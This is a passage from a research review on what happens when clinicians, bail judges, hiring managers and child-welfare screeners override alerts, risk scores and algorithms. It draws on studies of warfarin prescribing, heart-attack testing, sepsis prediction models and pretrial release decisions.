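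Clinicians therefore do not dismiss every alert. Fatigue could still affect how they respond to alerts of a single type, for example by causing them to miss one dangerous interaction among dozens of trivial ones. Researchers cannot tell from override logs whether a clinician was fatigued or made a considered decision. EHRIntelligence's *Users Override Clinical Decision Support Alerts at High Rates* describes a newly installed system in which users overrode every kidney alert, which either could explain. A better test would vary the number of irrelevant alerts and compare how clinicians respond to the same important ones.

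Hospitals can reduce alert fatigue by removing alerts that are usually wrong. The Dutch study found that a few drug pairs accounted for most of the interaction overrides, so switching off a few rules could remove many alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) looks for allergy alerts that are probably false because the patient's record shows they have tolerated the drug.

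Any filter may also remove some correct alerts. Suppose a filter removes 80% of the 990 false alerts in the earlier example and 5 of the 90 correct ones. The positive predictive value rises from 8% to 30%. If clinicians previously acted on 45 of the 90 correct alerts, they must act on at least 45 of the remaining 85, or 53%, for the filter to do no harm. That is a small increase from the original 50%, but a hospital that counts only the alerts it removes will not know whether clinicians have reached 53%.

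## Patient outcomes when clinicians depart from risk scores and warnings

Chart reviewers can judge whether a doctor had a good reason to override a medication alert, but they rarely know what would have happened if the doctor had followed it. Some research on heart disease, stroke and sepsis estimates how patients would have fared if their clinicians had followed a risk score or responded to a warning. These estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. In the best-known study, which examined blood thinners, the same team has reached two nearly opposite conclusions.

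### Chest-pain rules that few doctors used

Chest pain leads to more than 8 million emergency department visits a year in the United States, and doctors sometimes send home patients who are having heart attacks. Hess, Wells and colleagues (2008), in *A study to derive a clinical decision rule for triage*, cite American data in which doctors missed 2.1% of heart attacks and a Canadian study in which they missed 4.6%. To avoid this, doctors admit many people who turn out to have no heart disease. *Effectiveness of the Chest Pain Choice decision aid in emergency department patients* puts the cost at $3 billion to $10 billion a year.

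Researchers hoped that formulas for estimating a patient's risk would improve doctors' decisions. In a 1995 trial, Lee and colleagues gave doctors risk information about patients with chest pain, but the doctors' care did not change. The trial therefore can't show whether patients would have done better if doctors had acted on the information. By 2014 researchers had validated several newer rules, but clinicians had not widely adopted any of them.

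Doctors may have had good reasons to depart from risk scores. According to *Chest pain triage* (Willemsen and van ’t Hof, 2021), earlier rules for general practice failed because they either missed too many serious heart problems or raised too many false alarms. General practitioners have only the patient's history and a physical examination to go on, and they avoid missing many cases by referring a fairly large number of people to hospital. Even in an emergency department, the history, a heart tracing and a single set of blood tests are not enough to identify patients who can safely go home, as Hess and colleagues note, so a formula that uses only those facts can't reliably identify them either.

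### Blood thinners for atrial fibrillation

Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, makes a stroke about five times as likely. Warfarin, a blood thinner, prevents many of these strokes but can cause life-threatening bleeding. Researchers developed the CHADS2 score to help doctors decide whom to treat. Patients get one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for a previous stroke. American guidelines from 2006 recommended a blood thinner for patients with two or more points and allowed aspirin alone for the rest.

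*Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2022) examined 113,270 patients newly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation in the US Veterans Health Administration between 2002 and 2013. To separate physicians who weren't using the guideline from those who knew it and departed from it, the study searched the notes of nearly 5,800 physicians for their first mention of the stroke risk score. Before that mention, physicians prescribed a blood thinner to about half of their patients, almost regardless of the score. Afterward, prescriptions fell by 4.9 percentage points for low-scoring patients and rose by 1.6 points for high-scoring ones, but these physicians still went against the guideline in more than 40% of cases.

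Physicians choose whom to treat, so comparing strokes among treated and untreated patients would not measure the harm from those departures. Trials show that warfarin prevents strokes, but in the veterans' records, treated patients had slightly more strokes than untreated patients with similar recorded characteristics, probably because physicians had treated the patients at higher risk.

Abaluck and colleagues therefore took the drug's effect from eight randomized trials. They used machine learning to estimate how much warfarin lowers the one-year risk of stroke for patients with different characteristics, and checked the estimates by repeatedly leaving out one trial and predicting its results from the others. The predictions identified patients who benefited more, but exaggerated the differences between patients by a factor of about two, so the researchers scaled down the differences before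 applying the estimates to each veteran. Warfarin's predicted benefit ranged from about 3 to 6 percentage points. The trials showed no reliable differences between patients in how much bleeding the drug caused, so the team assumed that it raised everyone's bleeding risk by 1.8 points.

With these estimates, they could calculate how many strokes different ways of choosing patients would prevent. The last column follows from their finding that treating everyone would prevent 409 strokes per 10,000 patients in a year.

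| How patients are chosen | Share treated | Strokes prevented per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 49.8% | 204 |
| By physicians, as they actually did | 49.8% | 202 |
| By physicians who all use the score at their discretion | 50.6% | 207 |
| Strictly by CHADS2 | 49.8% | 230 |
| Strictly by predicted stroke benefit | 49.8% | 247 |

Physicians did no better than chance at choosing the patients whom warfarin would protect most from stroke. Prescribing strictly by CHADS2 would have prevented 14% more strokes with the same number of prescriptions, and the best available score would have prevented 22% more (24% in the first version of the paper, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2020). Among all the veterans in the study, that is about 320 and 500 more strokes prevented in the first year, respectively.

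If the physicians were using private information, the patients they tended to treat should have benefited more than the researchers' estimates predicted. Abaluck and colleagues identified the kinds of patients the physicians favored and found that similar people in the trials had not benefited more than predicted. The team also added records of falls, frailty, earlier bleeding, and liver and kidney disease, but these explained little of the physicians' choices. On this evidence, most departures from the guideline were mistakes.

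### What happens if bleeding risk varies

The team largely reversed that conclusion in *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2025), which questions the assumption that warfarin causes the same amount of bleeding in everyone. The trials enrolled patients at fairly low risk of bleeding. About 2.7% of untreated trial patients had a serious bleed, compared with a predicted average of 5.0% for the veterans. Veterans with more to gain from warfarin also tended to have a higher risk of bleeding (correlation of about 0.4).

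Which of two patients should have priority for warfarin can depend on whether the drug adds a fixed amount to bleeding risk or raises it proportionally. Suppose warfarin would cut one man's stroke risk by 6 percentage points and another's by 3, and their risks of a serious bleed without the drug are 8% and 2%. If warfarin adds 1.8 points to each man's bleeding risk, it prevents 3.3 strokes for every bleed it causes in men like the first and 1.7 in men like the second, so the first man should have priority. But if it raises each man's existing bleeding risk by 36%, it adds 2.9 points for the first man and 0.7 for the second. It then prevents 2.1 strokes per bleed in men like the first and 4.2 in men like the second, so the second man should have priority. CHADS2 would still favor the first man, because it doesn't account for bleeding.

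In a simulated population of physicians, none outperformed the CHADS2 score if the bleeding caused by warfarin was unrelated to its benefit. If the bleeding was proportional to the patient's existing risk, more than 90% of the physicians outperformed the score, and strict adherence to it could be worse than treating patients at random.

The trials give only weak evidence about which assumption is closer to the truth. Comparisons between trials are too imprecise to settle the question. Within the trials, patients with a higher predicted risk of bleeding bled more if they received the drug, which favors the second assumption. However, the same predictions failed for patients who didn't receive it, so they may not be a good measure of existing risk. Choosing patients strictly by score would prevent more strokes under either assumption, but it would avoid extra bleeding only under the first.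 Under the second, the extra bleeding could outweigh the strokes prevented, so departing from the guideline could leave patients better off overall.

Physicians as a group may also have better judgment than any one of them. Chan, a member of the team, reports in a summary of *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* that ranking patients by how likely physicians in general were to treat them worked better than strictly following known guidelines. Pooling physicians' choices removes individual inconsistency, as did Dawes's formulas, which were built from judges' own ratings.

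Other research suggests many departures are deliberate. Brunetti, Presta and colleagues (2025) think it likely that doctors often choose not to prescribe blood thinners to older patients because the net benefit is uncertain when life expectancy is limited. Shah, van Walraven and colleagues point out that guidelines don't account for the chance that a patient will die of something else first, which may reduce the benefit of preventing a stroke.

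Relying more on a risk score does not always help patients. *ABC-AF study* (American Heart Association, 2025) summarizes a randomized trial in which patients whose treatment followed a newer score had 3.18 strokes or deaths per 100 patient-years, compared with 2.67 under standard care, a difference that could be due to chance. Later evidence can also support doctors who treated more people than a guideline required. *ESC Congress 2026* (epocrates, 2026) describes a trial in which newer blood thinners reduced thromboembolic events (clots that block a blood vessel) in patients at intermediate risk, for whom current guidelines recommend only considering treatment.

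### Testing for heart attack

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022) examined how emergency physicians decide whom to test for a blocked coronary artery. The physicians never saw the researchers' model, so the study shows where good advice could have improved their decisions, but not how they would have responded to it.

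The data cover 246,265 visits to one highly ranked US hospital between 2010 and 2015. Physicians tested patients after 2.9% of visits, either with a stress test, which monitors the heart under exertion, or with catheterization, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries. About 15% of the tested patients then received a stent or bypass surgery, which the researchers counted as a positive result. They trained a model to predict positive results from 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived, and evaluated it on other patients.

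Overtesting was fairly easy to measure because the test results were known. Testing cost about $1.35 million per year of life saved in the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, and about $46,000 in the highest-risk fifth. The average was just under $90,000, which looked like reasonable value, but 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved. These amounts assume that treatment removes a quarter of the harm from a blockage.

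Undertesting was harder to establish because results existed only for patients whom physicians chose to test, a problem known as selective labels. Physicians tested only 38% of the highest-risk group. The model's predictions could not replace the missing results. Taken literally, they implied 2,738 positive results among untested high-risk patients, ten times the 266 that physicians found in the same part of the data. When the researchers added heart tracings, which the physicians had seen and the model had not, the predicted risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients. The physicians clearly had useful information that the model lacked, and a hospital that tested everyone the model flagged would have wasted many tests.

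Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and heart attacks diagnosed late among the untested patients over the next 30 days. Common chest-pain rules, such as the HEART score, recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event exceeds 2%. The rate was 1.1% among untested patients overall but 8.3% in the two highest-risk groups, which made up just under 1% of the untested. If physicians had left these high-risk patients untested because they knew the risk was low, few should have had an event.

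Among high-risk untested patients who did not get a heart tracing, 4.3% had a serious event within 30 days. Physicians had apparently not suspected a heart problem in these patients. If they had suspected one but thought the patient too frail for a stent or surgery, they would still have ordered a tracing, which is cheap, harmless and useful for choosing drugs.

The researchers also used a natural experiment. Some triage shifts sent more patients for testing than others, and patients do not choose their shift. Patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts were similar in age, sex, income and risk factors for heart disease. If shifts differ only in how much they test, dividing the difference in deaths by the difference in testing gives the effect of a test on the patients whose testing depended on the shift:

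effect of a test = (difference in death rate between shifts) / (difference in testing rate between shifts)

Across all patients, more testing made no detectable difference to health. But in the highest-risk fifth, patients who arrived during the highest-testing shifts were about 2.6 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the lowest-testing shifts, a reduction of about a third.

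That effect looks too large to come from testing alone. On Monday evenings, for example, the highest-testing shifts tested 19.9% of these high-risk patients and the lowest-testing shifts 16.8%, a gap of 3.1 points. If that gap is typical, the formula gives 2.6 / 3.1, or more than eight deaths prevented for every ten extra tests. A treatment that removes a quarter of the harm from a blockage could not prevent that many. Another of the researchers' models suggests that testing rates varied more between shifts, which would make the effect less extreme. But chance, or better care of other kinds on the high-testing shifts, probably explains part of the effect.

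The amount of undertesting is also uncertain. The most cautious estimate is that the tests physicians failed to order equaled 15.6% of those they ordered. The highest estimate, 99.5%, assumes that testing is as worthwhile for untested patients as for tested patients with the same predicted risk. Using insurance claims from a national sample of 4.4 million Medicare visits, the researchers classed 53% of tests as overtesting and estimated that the missing tests equaled at least 18% of those performed. The claims contain no electrocardiograms or laboratory results, so the researchers could not check as carefully whether physicians had suspected a problem.

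Physicians seem to have erred partly because they considered too few facts. The formula that best matched their decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted the test results used 224. Physicians gave reasonable weight to most of the facts they used, but they tested too many patients with chest pain, the best-known symptom, and overlooked combinations of less obvious signs. Paying hospitals to test less would not correct this, because shifts that did less testing tested fewer high-risk patients as well as fewer low-risk ones.

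### Sepsis alerts that clinicians confirmed quickly

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save lives, so a slow response to a correct warning could be deadly. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, a machine-learning warning system, at several hospitals. Among patients with sepsis, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die than those whose alert went unconfirmed for longer. According to Medical Xpress (2022), the difference after adjusting for other differences between the groups was 4.5 percentage points among patients the system had also flagged as high risk, and smaller among patients overall. Several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which sells the system.

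Delay may not explain the whole difference, because clinicians may confirm alerts sooner for patients who were going to do better anyway. A high fever with an obvious infection is easy to diagnose, so a clinician may confirm the alert at once and would have started antibiotics without it. Patients with vague symptoms take longer to diagnose and may be more likely to die however quickly anyone reads the alert. If delay did cause the whole difference, ignoring alerts would be among the most harmful kinds of discounting in medicine.

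The table shows how this could produce a false benefit. Suppose 500 patients have typical symptoms and a 10% risk of death, and another 500 have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of alerts for the first group and 40% for the second, and confirming an alert does not affect survival.

| | Alert confirmed promptly | Alert not confirmed promptly |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with typical symptoms | 400 | 100 |
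| Patients with confusing symptoms | 200 | 300 |
| Deaths | 80 | 70 |
| Death rate | 13.3% | 17.5% |

The difference is 4.2 points, even though the alerts had no effect. Adjusting for severity would remove this difference if the records showed which patients had confusing symptoms, but clinicians often respond to things that nobody writes down.

Staffing could have a similar effect, because a nurse with four patients can open an alert, give antibiotics and notice when someone gets worse sooner than a nurse with eight. Early deaths can also distort the comparison, because a patient who dies an hour after the alert has had less opportunity for a prompt confirmation than one who survives. But if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death, prompt confirmation will seem less useful than it is.

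Comparing patients on the same ward during the same shift would remove most differences in staffing, but not differences in how recognizable the illness was. To remove those, researchers need the response to vary for reasons unrelated to the patient's condition, as heart testing did across triage shifts. They could compare patients whose risk scores fall just above and just below the level that triggers an alert, since these patients are almost equally ill. Randomized trials that show alerts for only some patients provide stronger evidence. Both designs measure the effect of the alert, not of the clinician's response. Dividing that effect by the increase in prompt treatment gives the effect of responding, provided that the alert helps patients in no other way.

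Even a reliable estimate from patients with sepsis would cover only correct alerts. A hospital that wants staff to answer every alert also has to consider the time staff spend on patients without sepsis and the unnecessary antibiotics those patients receive, both of which depend on how accurate the system is.

### A sepsis model that clinicians had reason to ignore

Epic, a major supplier of hospital records software, released a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, including 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.63, which means the model would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At the alert level the researchers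 examined, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases even though it flagged 18% of all hospitalizations.

The model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, and the patient had sepsis in 843 of them, or 12%. In most of those 843 cases, doctors had already given timely antibiotics. Only 183 of the flagged patients, about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received timely treatment, so only they might have been treated sooner if clinicians had acted on the alerts. Even if all of them had been, responding to every alert would have been worthwhile only if a late treatment was at least 37 times as bad as a needless check. That may be true if the check is a quick look at the chart, but probably not if it is a full round of blood tests and antibiotics.

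The model may have looked more accurate than it was because some of its inputs reflected what doctors already suspected. The original version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed antibiotics could raise the patient's score. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received any tests or treatment. An alert that mostly repeats what clinicians already suspect gives them little reason to change their plan, even when it is correct.

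The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with areas under the curve from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports worse performance at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Some of the disagreement over accuracy comes from how researchers define sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the 2021 study's researchers calls those codes imprecise.

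Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on about 227,000 hospital visits in four health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the alert level set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. These results exclude the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases that developed within the first hour, before a blood count was available.

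Ignoring the new version could be more harmful. When it was right, it typically identified sepsis 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test, depending on the health system. Wong, Currey and colleagues measured accuracy, not survival, so their study does not show how many patients an earlier response would have saved. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the original version in August 2025, and encouraging their staff to trust its alerts could do more harm than good.

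## Court, hiring and child-protection records of decisions against a score

Some bail judges release more people than others, and defendants do not choose their judge. Researchers use these differences in release rates to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. In one American city, the estimates suggest that most judges made worse decisions when they overrode an algorithm and that a minority made better ones.

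### Learning from lenient judges

Bail records have outcomes only for people whom judges released, a problem known as selective labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on these records therefore predicts what people do given that a judge chose to release them, whereas a court needs a prediction for everyone.

Comparing lenient and strict judges can partly solve this problem. Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to a lenient judge and another 1,000 to a strict one, so the two groups are alike. The last column of the table shows what happens if a model detains another 200 of the people the lenient judge released.

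| | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Lenient judge, then model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 900 | 700 | 700 |
| Missed court | 135 | 91 | 75 |
| Share of those released | 15% | 13% | 10.7% |

Of the 200 people with the highest predicted risk, 60 missed court, so detaining those 200 would have left 75 missed dates. The strict judge released the same number of people, who missed 91 dates. This comparison uses only outcomes from court records, so it doesn't rely on guesses about what any detained person would have done.

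The comparison can't test how well the model would choose among the 100 people whom the lenient judge detained, but the records do limit how many court dates all 1,000 defendants could have missed if released. The total would have been 135 if none of the 100 missed court and 235 if they all did. The same calculation from the strict judge's records gives a much wider range, from 91 to 391. Researchers can narrow the range by extrapolating from the two judges' rates. Among released defendants, 13% missed court when a judge released 70% and 15% did when a judge released 90%, so a straight line through those rates gives 16% for a judge who releases everyone.

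Courts assign defendants to judges only approximately at random. In New York City, the judge a defendant sees depends on the courtroom and the shift, so researchers compare judges who worked the same kind of shift in the same courtroom and month. They also check that lenient and strict judges had similar defendants.

The straight line may also be wrong. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of filling in missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. If all judges detain a certain kind of defendant, there are no records of what such defendants do when released. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial.

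### New York judges and a model they never saw

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used differences between judges to evaluate a machine-learning model on New York City bail cases. In one simulation, letting the model decide cut crime by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York judges were supposed to consider.

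These figures estimate what might happen if the model replaced the judges. The judges never saw its predictions, so they could not have discounted them. Like older comparisons of experts and formulas, the simulation measures the gap in accuracy between the judges and the model, not the net loss from overriding its advice.

Nor does a gap in average accuracy prove that any particular judge made a mistake, since a judge may have had private information or a different view of how bad detention is. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, devised a test for mistakes that neither of these could explain. A judge who predicts accurately and cares only about missed court dates should release everyone whose risk is below some cutoff and detain everyone above it. For any two groups of defendants, this implies:

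rate of missed dates among those released in one group ≤ judge's cutoff ≤ rate that those detained in the other group would have had

Suppose that 40% of the high-scoring defendants a judge released missed court, and that the records of more lenient judges imply that at most 25% of the low-scoring defendants the judge detained would have done so. A judge with a risk cutoff low enough to justify those detentions would not have released the high-scoring group. Private information can't explain the pattern, because a judge who used it well would still have released only people below the cutoff.

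*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases in its sample, who together heard 243,118 cases between 2008 and 2013. Between five and eight of them failed, depending on which characteristics the judges could legitimately care about. Those counts are corrected for the failures that testing 25 judges will produce by chance. Without the correction, 12 to 14 failed.

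The judges who failed the test treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. Their clearest mistakes all involved people in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk, and no judge failed when the test covered only the middle of the range. This is surprising if we expect judges to struggle most with close calls, and it suggests that a score could help most where it gives a clear answer.

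The test still depends on assumptions about what judges want. A judge who is more lenient toward married defendants could fail the test without making a prediction error if marital status is related to the risk of missing court but isn't recorded in the data. A judge who passes may also have made mistakes that the data were too imprecise to reveal.

Rambachan and Ludwig also simulated replacing the judges who failed with a statistical rule. The rule did better at most of the weights they gave to the harm of detaining someone unnecessarily, but at weights between 0.3 and 0.8 on their scale, it did no better or did worse. Their comparison is cautious because it uses the least favorable result the data allow for both the rule and the judges.

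### Judges who overrode an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges who saw an algorithm's advice, in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm added up points for facts such as age and earlier arrests. Each judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain.

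The algorithm recommended detention for about 16% of defendants, and judges overrode 54% of those recommendations. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release, and 18% of recommendations overall.

A judge may override a recommendation simply because they are stricter or more lenient than the algorithm's designers. To separate strictness from accuracy, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many people would have missed court or been rearrested had the judge released the 80% with the lowest scores. They estimated the missing outcomes by extrapolating from the more lenient judges. Without this step, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

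They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6 percentage points). On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. They calculate that releasing the same number of people by score would have prevented about 300 offenses a year, including missed court dates, with a social cost of about $2.8 million.

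An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random, but this figure is much less certain than the others, with a standard error of 14 points. It depends on an estimate that 14.7% of defendants would have offended if judges had released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those whom judges did release. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that about 9% of those detained would have offended, a lower rate than among those released. If the 14.7% were off by one point, the 9% would change by about six points, so the judges as a group may have done somewhat better than chance.

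Judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and about 13 of those released offended. Releasing all 100 would keep 17 more people out of jail and raise the number of offenders to about 15, although the share of released people who offend would fall. Angelova and colleagues value the extra earnings and government benefits from releasing everyone at about $58 million a year, so most of the money at stake comes from unnecessary detention rather than from crime.

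The comparison with the algorithm gave similar results when the researchers changed the method of extrapolation or counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes. A more sophisticated machine-learning model beat an estimated 95% of the judges, which suggests that the existing algorithm was not unusually hard to beat.

### What set the better judges apart

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. The data were too noisy to identify these judges individually with confidence, so Angelova and colleagues classed a judge as low-skill if there was at least a 90% chance that the judge did worse than the algorithm, and as high-skill otherwise. The high-skill group therefore probably includes some judges who were slightly worse than the algorithm. Judges' performance in the first half of the period predicted their performance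 in the second half, so the differences between them were not just luck.

Judges in the two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for people with similar scores. Experience, sex, race, political party and a law degree did not predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but the researchers found no clear explanation for this.

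The difference seems to lie in how judges used private information. The researchers modeled each group's decisions using the same facts as the algorithm. The two models were about equally accurate, and both were slightly less accurate than the algorithm. The low-skill judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, as Dawes's students had, while the high-skill judges did better than theirs. Part of this contrast follows from the method, because the researchers had sorted the judges by the same outcomes.

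Most of the private information was in the report, which included details that the algorithm ignored. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. Low-skill judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although these facts were weak predictors of risk. They were more likely to release people whom court staff had flagged for an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, even though these flags predicted misconduct.

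Low-skill judges also overreacted to unrelated cases. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rates barely changed. A different judge had usually released the arrested person, and the arrest provided no information about the next defendant. Release rates soon returned to normal, and the additional detentions did not detectably reduce misconduct among those released.

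High-skill judges required money bail less often than other judges and attached other conditions more often. At the same risk score, they were 9 percentage points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment or testing, and 13 points more likely to require supervision. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones also reported giving more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race.

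These conditions make the high-skill judges' results harder to interpret. If treatment or supervision prevents offenses, defendants whose judge orders more of it will commit fewer offenses than the algorithm's score predicts, even if the judge is no better than the algorithm at choosing whom to release. The overrides would still have helped, but through treatment or supervision that the algorithm never recommended. In that case, teaching other judges to use these conditions might reduce offenses more than teaching them to predict who will offend.

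### Whether giving judges a score improved decisions

Angelova and colleagues' study does not establish whether judges decided better with the score than they would have without it. The Dane County trial provides some evidence on this, because the judge saw the formula's recommendation in a randomly selected set of cases.

Random assignment also deals with selective labels in a different way. Call it an error when a judge requires cash bail from someone who would have appeared in court without it, or releases someone without a deposit who then misses court. Let *C* be the number of people given cash bail, *M* the number released without a deposit who missed court, and *T* the number in the whole group who would have missed court if nobody had needed a deposit. Cash bail was justified for *T* − *M* people and unjustified for the other *C* − (*T* − *M*). The total is then:

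errors = *M* + *C* − (*T* − *M*) = *C* + 2*M* − *T*

Nobody knows *T*, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when researchers compare them. Suppose each group has 500 hearings. With the score, the judge requires cash bail in 150 hearings, and 70 of the other defendants miss court. Without the score, the judge requires cash bail in 140, and 75 of the others miss court. Both groups have 290 − *T* errors, so the score has made the judge stricter but not more accurate.

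In the trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not make the judge's cash-bail decisions more accurate. Overriding them seems to have done little harm, because following them in every case would generally have led to worse decisions.

This result can be consistent with the mid-Atlantic findings. When the Dane County formula disagreed with the judge, it usually recommended the harsher option. A formula may rank defendants well but set its threshold for cash bail too low, so following it causes many unnecessary cash-bail orders. Angelova and colleagues excluded threshold errors by holding each judge's release rate fixed. Their estimates show what better ranking could achieve, whereas the Dane County comparison tests the recommendations as the court received them.

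Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons other than its accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, if a released defendant later commits a crime, the judge may face less blame if the algorithm recommended release.

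Elections offer another test of whether following more advice helps. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that just before the vote, judges running for reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterward. The increase was limited to recommendations to detain, which protected the judges from criticism. Misconduct rates changed little.

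### Hiring managers who overruled a test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied job testing at 15 firms that hired low-skilled service workers. Managers saw applicants' test results but could hire someone with a lower rating. According to Angelova and colleagues, managers who more often overrode the test made worse hires. Hoffman, Kahn and Li judged hires mainly by how long they stayed in the job.

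Comparing managers who had similar applicants partly avoids the selective labels problem. Managers who often overrode the test made hires who left sooner than those of managers who followed it. If they had mostly been using private information from interviews, their hires should have stayed longer.

But this compares managers, not individual decisions to accept or reject advice. Managers who often overrule a test may also train new workers badly or give them unpopular shifts, which would make people leave sooner no matter whom the manager hired. Length of stay is also an incomplete measure of a good hire, since a manager might reasonably prefer a productive worker who will leave after a year to a mediocre one who will stay for three.

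Hiring managers who overrode the algorithm more often tended to make worse decisions, but bail judges' skill was unrelated to how often they overrode theirs. Ranking people by override rate might therefore help an employer identify some poor decision-makers, but it probably wouldn't help a court do so.

### Call screeners who resisted wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a score that estimates the risk to the child and decide whether the county should investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used a technical fault that had made the software miscalculate some scores. The researchers could recalculate the scores, so they knew which ones had been wrong when staff saw them.

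The call screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know the scores were faulty, so they must have noticed other information that did not fit. The caller's account and the family's records could show them that a family looked much safer or more dangerous than its score suggested.

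This study provides some of the clearest evidence that people can override the right cases in real work. If the county had banned overrides, the faulty scores would have determined more decisions. However, the study compares decisions with corrected scores, not with what later happened to the children, so it doesn't show how much harm the screeners prevented. People may also find it easier to spot a faulty calculation than a subtler error. If the software omits a long history of referrals, a screener who reads the file may notice, but nobody could easily tell from a single file that the model gives such histories slightly too much weight.

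The bail judges mostly failed at a similar task, perhaps partly because they had a different kind of mistake to catch. Screeners did well where some scores contained errors that other information could reveal. The bail scores were probably calculated correctly, so the judges had to find exceptions that the formula could not account for, and most of the additional facts in their reports were weak guides to risk.

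### Aims that a score leaves out

Some overrides may reflect a judge's other goals rather than prediction errors. A bail algorithm might estimate only the chance of a missed court date, while the judge also cares about violent crime, the defendant's job or the children the defendant looks after. If the judge releases a single parent who is fairly likely to miss court, a researcher who counts only missed court dates will record a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues raised this problem and checked several alternatives. In their simulations, the model could reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime.

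Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in their city allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They also weighted offenses by their cost to society, in case low-skill judges were focusing on preventing the most serious ones, and still found that 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. They then divided defendants by race, age, education or the severity of the charge, because a preference for releasing young people, for example, could not explain poor choices among young people. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

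These checks cannot rule out every other aim. For example, judges may have quietly considered family circumstances within each group. But such aims would have to be common among low-skill judges and would not easily explain why those judges detained more people after an unrelated violent crime.

The objection is stronger in sentencing, where judges may consider punishment and blame as well as future risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examined Virginia's use of a risk score in felony sentencing. People with higher scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores shorter ones, but the study found no detectable improvement in public safety. According to HDSI (2021), Harvard's data science initiative, incarceration did not fall overall either, although the state had explicitly introduced the score to reduce it.

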